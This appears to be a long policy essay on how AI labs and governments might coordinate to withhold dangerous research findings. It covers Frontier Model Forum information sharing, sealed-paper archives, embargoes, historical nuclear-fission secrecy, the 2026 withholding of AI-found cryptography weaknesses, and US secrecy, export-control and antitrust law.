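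The members say the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. But its public accounts don't include the text of the agreement, the number of items shared, any specific incident or the names of the members that contributed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members share regularly or one or two do most of the sharing, which matters because each lab is tempted to read what the others share without contributing.

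These accounts describe no obligation on members to withhold their own research. A lab could tell the other five about a jailbreak and publish it the same day. The Forum describes the exchange as confidential, which presumably prevents the other labs from publishing the finding but not the lab that made it. The Forum also considers some tools too sensitive to release publicly and plans to share them with the wider safety community instead. Its members are therefore used to keeping some material within a trusted group, which is a modest start towards coordinated restriction.

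By April 2026 the Forum was also serving a more commercial purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to distil their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). There is also a safety reason to do this. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee in June that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But each company would have wanted to stop the copying anyway. Their cooperation shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information quickly when it helps all of them against outsiders, but it gives little evidence that they would keep a promise that went against their own interests.

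### Who is outside the Forum

The Forum leaves out Grok's developer, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI), along with startups such as Thinking Machines and all the Chinese labs. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't exclude most of them, because a model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least twelve months. The best Chinese models usually trail the frontier by less than a year, so several would probably qualify.

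The other requirements are harder to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to publicly acknowledge that frontier AI is risky, publish guidelines for managing the risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. The company must also support outside safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These are sensible conditions for a safety group, but they tend to exclude the developers whose restraint the members would most need. A Chinese lab would also be joining a group that shares information about how to stop Chinese labs from copying its members' models.

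The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Meanwhile, three of its members have been planning a more ambitious body without the others. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

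*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Its reported tasks don't include deciding which research to publish, and the companies haven't said how it would enforce its rules. FINRA's fines and expulsions work because US law requires most brokerages to belong to it, but a lab that disliked the new authority's rules could leave.

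The new body may also start with fewer companies than the Forum has. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up AI safety organisation, launching as early as the end of this year") that the body's first round of assessments probably won't cover Meta or many open-source developers. The membership rules weren't settled, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would shut out competitors.

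### Review boards and sealed papers

Labs that restrict disclosure together need a way to decide which findings to withhold. In 2023, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggested in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that each lab set up a review board with at least one person from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would recommend publishing a paper, withholding it or removing certain details. The workload looked manageable, since OpenAI had listed only 18 publications for 2022 and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to choose three to ten major decisions for full review. They mentioned a board shared by several labs but left its design to later work.

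Wasil and colleagues recognize that, under their own proposal, employees may fear retaliation if they advise against publishing a paper their bosses are excited about. A shared board could solve this problem, but labs would have to show it the methods they most want to hide from one another. To illustrate the risk, Wasil and colleagues suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 99.5% chance of keeping it. If 100 people know, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. (They give 60%, which is the chance that nobody leaks it.) Adding a five-person board raises the chance of a leak to 41%. If the lab instead consulted 100 people at each of the Forum's other five members, 600 people would know, and the chance would be 95%. A shared board should therefore be small, and its members shouldn't report back to their own labs.

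Labs could use the same questionnaire to coordinate without showing each other anything. Wasil and colleagues drafted one with questions such as how much a publication would help incautious developers and what would happen if other groups published similar work. Labs that answered the same questions would still reach different decisions, but they would at least consider the same risks.

A board whose advice isn't binding may also fail under pressure. In 2011 a US biosecurity board asked scientists to remove crucial methods from a paper on how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. But the board changed its mind after seeing a revised version, and *Science* published the paper in June 2012, during the pause. In this case scientists found it easier to stop work together than to withhold a finished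 result.

An agreement to withhold research is hard to keep partly because researchers who stay silent can lose credit to another team. Wasil and colleagues proposed that researchers write up a dangerous finding, put a trusted date on it and store it in an encrypted archive. They would publish it once another team published something sufficiently similar, and could choose to publish it if nobody had done so after a set time. Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, so that he could later prove he had found it first. A lab today could publish a cryptographic hash of its paper, which is a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but lets anyone check that the paper matches it once the lab releases the paper.

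In the earlier case of two labs with the same dangerous result, a lab that published alone gained 1 point (3 for credit minus 2 for the danger). If the silent lab has a dated, sealed paper that it can open to claim half the credit, the lab that publishes gets only 1.5 − 2, or −0.5. It would get 0 by staying silent, so it no longer gains by publishing first.

This works only if the lab thinks its rival probably has the result. If that probability is *q*, publishing is worth 1 − 1.5*q* on average, which is negative only when *q* is above two thirds, so a lab that thinks its rival doesn't have the result still gains by publishing. Wasil and colleagues also accept that the two teams would have to share the credit, that people would argue about which papers are similar enough, and that useful safety findings could remain in the archive unpublished. They suggest an appeal process for such findings.

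### Embargoes and pauses

A simpler option is an embargo, in which labs agree to wait six months before publishing anything on a short list of topics, such as general methods for removing safeguards. A temporary promise is easier to keep than a permanent one because researchers know they will eventually be able to publish. But if the six months start when the research is finished, only the lab knows the start date. If the labs counted from the date on the sealed paper instead, they could check it. Each lab would also have a reason to seal its papers promptly, since that date establishes who was first.

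A six-month delay may be far too long for one finding and too short for another. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, cybersecurity researchers often tell the people who can fix a flaw and wait for the fix before publishing the details. This suits a jailbreak, which a developer may be able to block, but not a cheaper way to train powerful models, because there may be nothing to fix.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a more complete scheme, in which developers respond together when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. The right-hand column adapts this scheme to publishing.

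| Step | Alaga and Schuett's scheme | Adapted to publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers or auditors test models for dangerous capabilities | Labs check finished research against an agreed list |
| 2 | A developer whose model fails pauses some of its work | A lab whose paper matches the list withholds it |
| 3 | Other developers learn of the danger and pause related work | Other labs learn of the danger and withhold related papers |
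| 4 | Developers analyse the capability and add safeguards | Labs analyse the finding and develop a defence |
| 5 | Developers resume once they meet safety thresholds | Labs publish once the defence is in use |

The third step, notifying rivals of a finding, is riskier in an agreement to withhold papers than in an agreement to pause research. If all the labs have stopped related work, none of them can exploit the notice. Labs that only withhold papers can continue the research, so a notice may speed them up. The lab sending it would need to word it vaguely or send it only to a board.

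Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of their scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and developers face only public pressure. That would work even less well for publishing, since the public can't pressure a lab over a paper it doesn't know about. In another version, developers agree among themselves to pause. Labs could adapt this version to publishing by writing down the list of topics and a penalty for breaking the agreement, although antitrust law may limit what they can promise one another.

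In the most promising version for publishing, several developers share an auditor. Each lab would submit its sensitive papers in confidence, and the auditor would decide which to withhold. No lab would have to show its methods to a rival, and the auditor could see when two labs had independently found the same thing. It could then warn them that the secret probably wouldn't last and that they should work on a defence quickly. It would have to be careful about what else it told them, because a lab that learned it was the only one with a result would know it could have all the credit. In the remaining version, the law requires developers to test and pause, so the labs no longer decide whether to do so.

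### What happens when a lab breaks the agreement

A lab that publishes a forbidden paper is easy to catch but hard to punish. Everyone can see the paper, including the people the agreement was meant to keep it from, and the lab can't take it back. If the other labs retaliated by publishing their own dangerous findings, they would only add to the harm.

The other labs could exclude a lab that breaks the agreement from future information sharing. Suppose breaking the agreement is worth 1 point to a lab, as in the two-lab case without sealed papers, and membership is worth 0.3 points a year. If there is an 80% chance each year that membership will still matter the next year, an excluded lab loses 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …), or 1.2 points, so it does better to keep the agreement. If the chance is 50%, it loses only 0.3 points. A lab that expects the race to be settled soon therefore has little reason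 to fear exclusion. This is a serious weakness, because secrecy about methods would matter most in the final stages of the race.

A deposit would be a stronger deterrent. Each lab could pay a sum to a neutral party and lose it if an arbitrator found that the lab had broken the agreement. The labs would have to trust the arbitrator, and the sum would have to be large even for Google or Microsoft.

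Most disputes would probably be about whether the agreement covered a particular paper. Labs can reduce these by agreeing in advance on a scale for rating findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* begins to do this for jailbreaks. The framework rates a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The Forum designed it to help companies decide what to fix first, but a high score could also trigger an embargo. Ease of discovery is especially useful here, since there is little point in withholding a jailbreak that attackers will find on their own. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

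Private leaks are harder to punish because they are hard to prove. If a withheld method turns up at an outside lab, an employee may have leaked it, or the outside lab may have discovered it independently. Suppose that over a year there is a 10% chance of a leak and, separately, a 40% chance of independent discovery. The chance that the outside lab gets the method is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%. If it does, the chance that anyone leaked it is 10/46, or about 22%. Split equally among six members, that is less than 4% each, which isn't enough to accuse anyone.

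Labs can make leaks easier to trace by recording who reads a document or by giving each reader a slightly different copy. These measures help with stolen files, but not when a researcher changes jobs and remembers how the method works, or when a lab doesn't want to find out who leaked.

An agreement among labs doesn't bind new companies that haven't signed it. Researchers who leave a member lab may still owe it confidentiality, but their startup doesn't have to withhold what it discovers itself. If the members stay silent, an outsider that publishes gets all the credit, so a successful agreement makes it more attractive to stay outside. The best response is to offer outsiders something in return for joining. Wasil and colleagues draw this lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear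 technology. AI labs could offer safety tools, help with testing and early warnings about vulnerabilities to developers who join an embargo.

### The physicists' attempts in 1939 and 1940

At the start of the nuclear age, physicists tried twice to act together to restrict publication, failing the first time but succeeding the second. The historian Spencer Weart recounts both attempts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

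By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps making a bomb possible. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, and suggested that physicists might keep such results out of print. Joliot didn't answer. In March his group detected the neutrons and published the result in *Nature*.

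Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had also found the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the date, but asked the journal to delay printing them. Szilard's circle then asked physicists abroad to delay publication too. British physicists were willing to cooperate, but in early April Joliot and his colleagues cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press already knew of related work in Washington. There was no longer much reason to hold back the Columbia papers, and they came out in mid-April. On April 22, Joliot's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which made a chain reaction look quite possible.

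German scientists responded within days. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. Physicists in Göttingen alerted the education ministry, and a group of experts met in Berlin on April 29 to plan uranium research. Withholding the papers from Paris and New York might not have delayed the Germans for long, because German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have looked for the neutrons themselves. But the papers saved them that work and made the danger obvious to officials.

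The second attempt came a year later, in spring 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that American scientists control publication on fission and other subjects of military value. The National Research Council set up a committee, and Breit ran its uranium group. According to Henry Smyth's official 1945 account of the bomb project, journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to Breit, who usually circulated them to the group and then told the editors whether to print them. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth reported that scientists cooperated completely. It came slightly too late for one important paper, on the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium. The *Physical Review* published it in June 1940, and British physicists protested.

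The committee had several advantages over Szilard. Physicists published mainly in journals, so Breit could work through a limited number of editors instead of persuading every laboratory. Authors also kept their claim to priority. The *Physical Review* received Louis Turner's paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium in May 1940 and published it in 1946 with the original date. This arrangement is very close to the sealed archive that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

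The war probably mattered more than either. In early 1939 physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was realistic, and Fermi himself disliked secrecy. By summer 1940 Germany had occupied Paris, and American physicists knew much more clearly whom they were keeping the results from. Even Joliot's group had stopped publishing such work after war broke out, and in October 1939 it left a sealed account of its chain-reaction research with the French Academy of Sciences. Soon afterwards governments took over most of the research. Voluntary review held for five years, but for much of that time few papers reached Breit's group because so many American physicists had gone into war work.

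The effect of this secrecy on Germany is uncertain. Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbed few neutrons, so pure graphite could be used in a reactor. A German measurement in 1941 made graphite look unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think publishing the American figure would have corrected the mistake, while others argue that the Germans rejected graphite because pure graphite was too expensive.

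A sudden halt in publication can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. If several frontier labs suddenly stopped publishing on one topic, rivals could draw the same kind of conclusion. To avoid this, labs would have to withhold a few results while still publishing ordinary work on the subject.

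AI labs don't depend on journals, but a frontier lab's employees usually need its permission to publish. If the Forum's six members applied the same rule, they could control their own papers at least as well as Breit's editors did, but they couldn't control anyone else's. In 1940 the committee didn't need German physicists to cooperate, because the Germans were behind in the work that mattered and had also stopped sharing openly. Chinese labs, however, are only months behind the frontier and publish a great deal.

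Breit's physicists also had no product on sale for rivals to distil. They were mostly on the same side, whereas labs in an AI agreement would still be competing for customers and staff.

Joliot's position in April 1939 was similar to that of an open AI developer today. He had a result that would bring him credit, he doubted that others would stay silent, and he had no strong reason to think that publishing would harm his own country. Szilard couldn't persuade him to withhold his work, but he changed his mind within months, after war began. An open developer might change its mind as quickly after a serious accident or attack that used published research, though by then the most useful papers might already be public.

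## Restriction arranged with governments

A government can look at several labs' secret results without competing with any of them and can warn the people who need protection. The fullest example so far is from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld weaknesses in widely used cryptography after consulting the US government.

Banks, websites and messaging services use cryptography to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that take ordinary computers far too long to solve, such as finding the two large prime factors of a number. If somebody finds a much faster method, users have to move to a different system, because the fault is in the mathematics and a software patch won't help. The US government has already approved post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

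### The cryptography discoveries

In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said each company had promptly reported its findings to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

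On November 30, before the public knew any of this, Anthropic published other research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model had found a theoretical attack on some of them. Anthropic had first shown the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Publishing this attack while withholding another makes sense if Anthropic's decision depended on how soon anyone could use them. The withheld weaknesses affect systems already in use, while the lattice attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Publishing the lattice attack also lets cryptographers check the new standards before everyone depends on them.

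On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, joined two other government offices in warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum systems. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists eight companies that backed the government the same day, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

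The warnings gave rivals some help. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies commonly use, though Matishak and Martin note that it didn't say anyone had weakened them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he couldn't give details of what his company had learned in a briefing, but that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A foreign lab now knows that AI can find such weaknesses and roughly where to look. The government could hardly have avoided this, because millions of users have to change their systems themselves.

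The next day the Financial Times reported that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

In their December 5 statement, the labs wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They gave no reason for withholding the dates, which would show rivals how quickly unreleased models were improving and which lab was first. The White House circulated the statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address*). Clayton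 reminded the companies of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six of them had signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### The reported request to pause

The government reportedly also asked the labs to stop some of the research, not just to refrain from publishing it. On December 3 the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by the following day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

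Axios gave a similar account on December 6 in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It reported that the labs and the administration had been talking privately since the summer, with Google less involved. The labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

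On December 8, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That denial doesn't rule out a narrow request, because labs could stop looking for ways to break codes without slowing AI in general. Two news organisations reported the request, so it probably happened in some form, although their sources may overlap.

It is much less clear how the labs responded. They didn't mention a request in their joint statement. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that they hadn't willingly agreed to a full pause.

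### One agreement or two

The joint statement does not mention an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their methods. Each could have reported to the government, taken its advice and decided to keep quiet without asking what the other would do. The case would then be two separate restrictions brokered by one government, with the NSA as the main agency. But by December 5 the companies were at least coordinating their public statements, and announcing together that they would not publish gave each some assurance that the other would stay quiet.

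The restriction was coordinated if either lab made its silence depend on the other's, but outsiders don't know whether either did. If a lab later wanted to publish, it would need to persuade the government, and if it had also made a promise to its rival, it would have to release the rival from its side of the bargain. Coordination could also affect how antitrust law treats the arrangement. The public evidence seems to fit best with two brokered restrictions followed by a coordinated announcement.

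The government did much the same job as the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed, except that it could also warn the public.

The joint announcement also reduced the temptation to publish first, because both labs got public credit for finding the weaknesses without revealing their methods.

But this was an easy case for a government because the labs had their own reasons to stay silent. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, and a lab that published a working attack would have endangered its own systems and taken much of the blame. The case is good evidence that labs will bring a dangerous result to a government when secrecy is in their own interest, but weak evidence that they would withhold something valuable for years because an agency asked.

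### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, thinks governments should distinguish careful disclosure from slower discovery. She welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

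Goldwasser opposed slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so they need researchers to keep trying. She also didn't think anyone could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few labs. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on trusting her motives. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument the next day.

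The best reply to her is that an adversary might steal what the lab finds. Suppose an adversary has a 20% chance of finding a certain weakness on its own within a year. If an American lab finds it first, there is a separate 10% chance that the adversary steals it. The lab's research then raises the adversary's chance of having the weakness from 20% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. But if the lab doesn't look, defenders get no warning, and an adversary that finds the weakness can use it for as long as nobody notices. That warning may be worth the extra 8 percentage points of risk.

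Once a government has decided to replace a system, finding a second or third way to attack it adds little to the warning but gives spies more to steal. The NSA's reported request then looks more reasonable than Goldwasser's argument suggests. A pause on all cryptography research would still be a mistake, because it would also stop labs from testing the replacements, as Anthropic's lattice papers do. A pause would be easier to defend if it covered only attacks on systems that people are already abandoning.

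The labs have also given no date for publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, but the government will take longer. A June 2026 executive order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems and gave agencies until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. Even waiting until 2035 to publish may not be entirely safe, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and changing systems won't protect messages that have already been copied. A six-month embargo, like Google DeepMind's, would be too short to help.

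### A secret regime

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He said the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He thought the administration's handling of the cryptography findings was smart, but said it was unclear why it kept the arrangement quiet.

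Some of the secrecy is official policy. An earlier executive order set up a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The letter argues that open findings help future researchers. After the December announcements, the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe went further in *The New Crypto Wars* (2026), calling for open foundations and accountable institutions and warning against "a permanent monopoly over discovery".

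The NSA's two jobs make the concern more serious. An agency that reads foreign messages can benefit when a weakness stays secret, even if the public would be safer knowing about it. In December the NSA told people to abandon vulnerable systems rather than keeping the weakness secret. But outsiders know this only because the agency acted publicly, and they wouldn't know if it had asked a lab to keep a discovery quiet and then used it.

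A lab could also use government secrecy as an excuse. If it withholds an embarrassing result and mentions confidential discussions with officials, outsiders can't tell whether the officials wanted it withheld. The government could reduce both problems without revealing any findings by publishing its rules for reviewing research and how many times it has asked a lab to withhold something.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

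The NSA once agreed to much more open rules. In the late 1970s, researchers at Stanford and MIT published the ideas behind modern internet cryptography, a field until then largely confined to intelligence agencies. The NSA worried that academic papers would expose weaknesses in American codes or help other countries strengthen theirs. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to bring the agency and academic researchers together.

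The resulting Public Cryptography Study Group began meeting in 1980. Its members came mostly from mathematical, computing and engineering societies, and the NSA's general counsel took part. They considered a compulsory system, which would have needed a new law, but in February 1981 they recommended a voluntary one as an experiment. Its main terms were:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it papers on cryptography before publication, and would define the subject as narrowly as it could.
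- It would review papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
- Authors and publishers could refuse the agency's requests.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was the only member to dissent. He thought that even voluntary review would discourage good research, and that businesses and private citizens needed strong cryptography as much as the government did. He believed the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of other researchers instead of holding them back. In 1978 the government had ordered Davida to keep his own cipher invention secret, but it withdrew the order within a couple of months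 after protests.

Davida lost the vote, but the review system never gave the NSA much control. Some authors sent in their papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Others ignored the system, which Congress never made compulsory, and academic cryptography grew quickly anyway.

Another weakness was that a company could not control every copy of a paper it had already sent out for comment. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper on new encryption methods, which the company submitted to the NSA. In 1989, the agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But an outside reviewer already had a copy and passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

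The 2026 arrangement is probably more effective, because the government is dealing with a few companies that already keep many secrets rather than hundreds of professors whose careers depend on publishing. It is also less accountable, because nobody has published its terms and a lab's researchers have no known committee to go to if they think the NSA is wrong.

Restriction arranged with governments may also be less voluntary. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a government directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Those measures applied to models rather than papers, but a lab that needs the government's goodwill to sell its next model will find it hard to refuse a request to limit what it publishes.

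### What US law already allows

The government has surprisingly little power to stop a private lab from publishing its own discovery, which helps explain why it relies on requests.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence or security agency considers disclosure harmful. Officials used this law against Davida. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly, and an inventor who knowingly breaks it risks a fine and up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force. They can cover inventions that the government didn't pay for, but in practice they affect only people who apply for patents. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret doesn't have to apply, and a purely mathematical discovery may not qualify for a patent.

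Export controls cover technical data as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send controlled designs or instructions abroad, or to show them to a foreign employee in the United States. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that cryptographers might break these rules by publishing or speaking at international meetings. In 1978 the Justice Department concluded that applying the rules to academic cryptography in this way would be unconstitutional, because the government would be deciding in advance what people could say.

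Current Commerce Department rules generally exempt published information, with some conditions for encryption software, as well as fundamental research that its authors intend to publish. A lab can usually take a method outside the rules by publishing it, but may need a licence to share it with a foreign colleague if it keeps the method private. Export controls can therefore help keep a method secret, but they are a poor way to stop a lab from publishing it.

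The government has recently extended these controls to AI models. According to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos were the first to apply directly to a model instead of hardware, and their legal basis was contested. The restrictions also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading testers of such models, which suggests that a blunt control can easily hurt safety work.

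By contrast, in 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it policy that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It followed several years of argument over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. Under the directive, if national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it rather than use vaguer restrictions. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy.

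NSDD-189 does little to keep research at frontier labs open. It defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and contrasts it with proprietary research. Most work on training methods at OpenAI or Anthropic is now proprietary in this sense. The directive also restrains the government but doesn't require anyone to publish, and because it is a presidential policy, another president could replace it.

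The US government usually can't classify a private lab's independent discovery. Outside a few areas such as nuclear weapons, it can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The reported request for a small team working closely with the NSA is significant because, if the team worked under a government contract, officials might be able to classify its results, and the lab could lose the right to publish them.

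### Labs in other countries

American secrecy rules have little power over foreign researchers. In early 1987 the US patent office imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli cryptographers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who had applied for a patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. They had done the work in Israel and already presented it to other researchers, and the office soon withdrew the order.

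Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged the wider problem when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". If in early 2027 the labs release models as capable as the ones that found the weaknesses, and Chinese developers trail by the seven months that Epoch AI estimates, the Chinese developers might match those models by autumn. That would be soon after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems, and years before the US government's deadlines. An equally capable model wouldn't necessarily find the same weaknesses, but its developers now have good reason to look for them. Silence could therefore protect organisations that change their systems as fast as the labs do, but it would do much less for everyone else.

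A Chinese lab that made the discovery might publish it for the credit, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning method. The lab might also report it to the Chinese government. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their network products to the authorities within two days, and have restricted sharing undisclosed flaws abroad. These rules may not cover a mathematical weakness, but the Chinese government would probably want to learn of one before the US government did.

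The United States could share its findings with Britain because the two countries' intelligence agencies have cooperated for decades. It can't easily ask a Chinese lab to withhold the same result, since the request would reveal what to look for. The American and Chinese governments could agree in advance that whichever first learned of such a weakness would warn everyone to change systems without revealing the method, much as the NSA did on December 2. That would require far less trust than sharing research, but each government would give up a chance to read the other's messages.

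## What antitrust law allows competing labs to agree

Anthropic and OpenAI may each have decided to keep their cryptography methods secret after talking to the government, or they may also have promised each other to do so. US antitrust law leaves a lab almost entirely free to keep its own research secret. But a court can examine a promise between two competitors to keep research secret, even if both were trying to prevent harm.

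### How Section 1 works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts interpret the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally recovers three times its losses. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

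Competitors can make an agreement without writing it down or even speaking, but acting alike isn't enough to count as one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out, and the customers gave no facts suggesting an agreement. As Felstead notes, courts don't treat a few large rivals as having agreed when they merely watch and adjust to one another.

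Parallel restriction is therefore lawful. When several labs stop describing their training methods, each has an obvious commercial reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that they had agreed to do it. Labs that all kept quiet about a dangerous result would have a harder time explaining their silence if publishing would have brought any one of them fame. Courts are readier to infer an agreement when companies do something that would make little business sense unless their rivals did it too. Unfortunately, dangerous results like these are also where labs most need an agreement. Each lab should record its own reasons for staying silent, such as the danger to its own customers.

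Labs can also agree through a go-between. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, naming all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer that the distributors had agreed with one another, since each knew that the plan depended on the others taking part. Labs that each hired the same auditor to decide what they could publish might face a similar argument.

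Labs take less legal risk by following the same rule independently than by agreeing to follow it. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a 2025 appeals court ruling on hotel-pricing software. The court held that competitors hadn't agreed with one another just by each choosing to use the same software. By analogy, labs could probably each adopt the same published questionnaire for reviewing papers, provided that none promised the others to follow it, but no court has considered such a case.

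### Public statements as evidence

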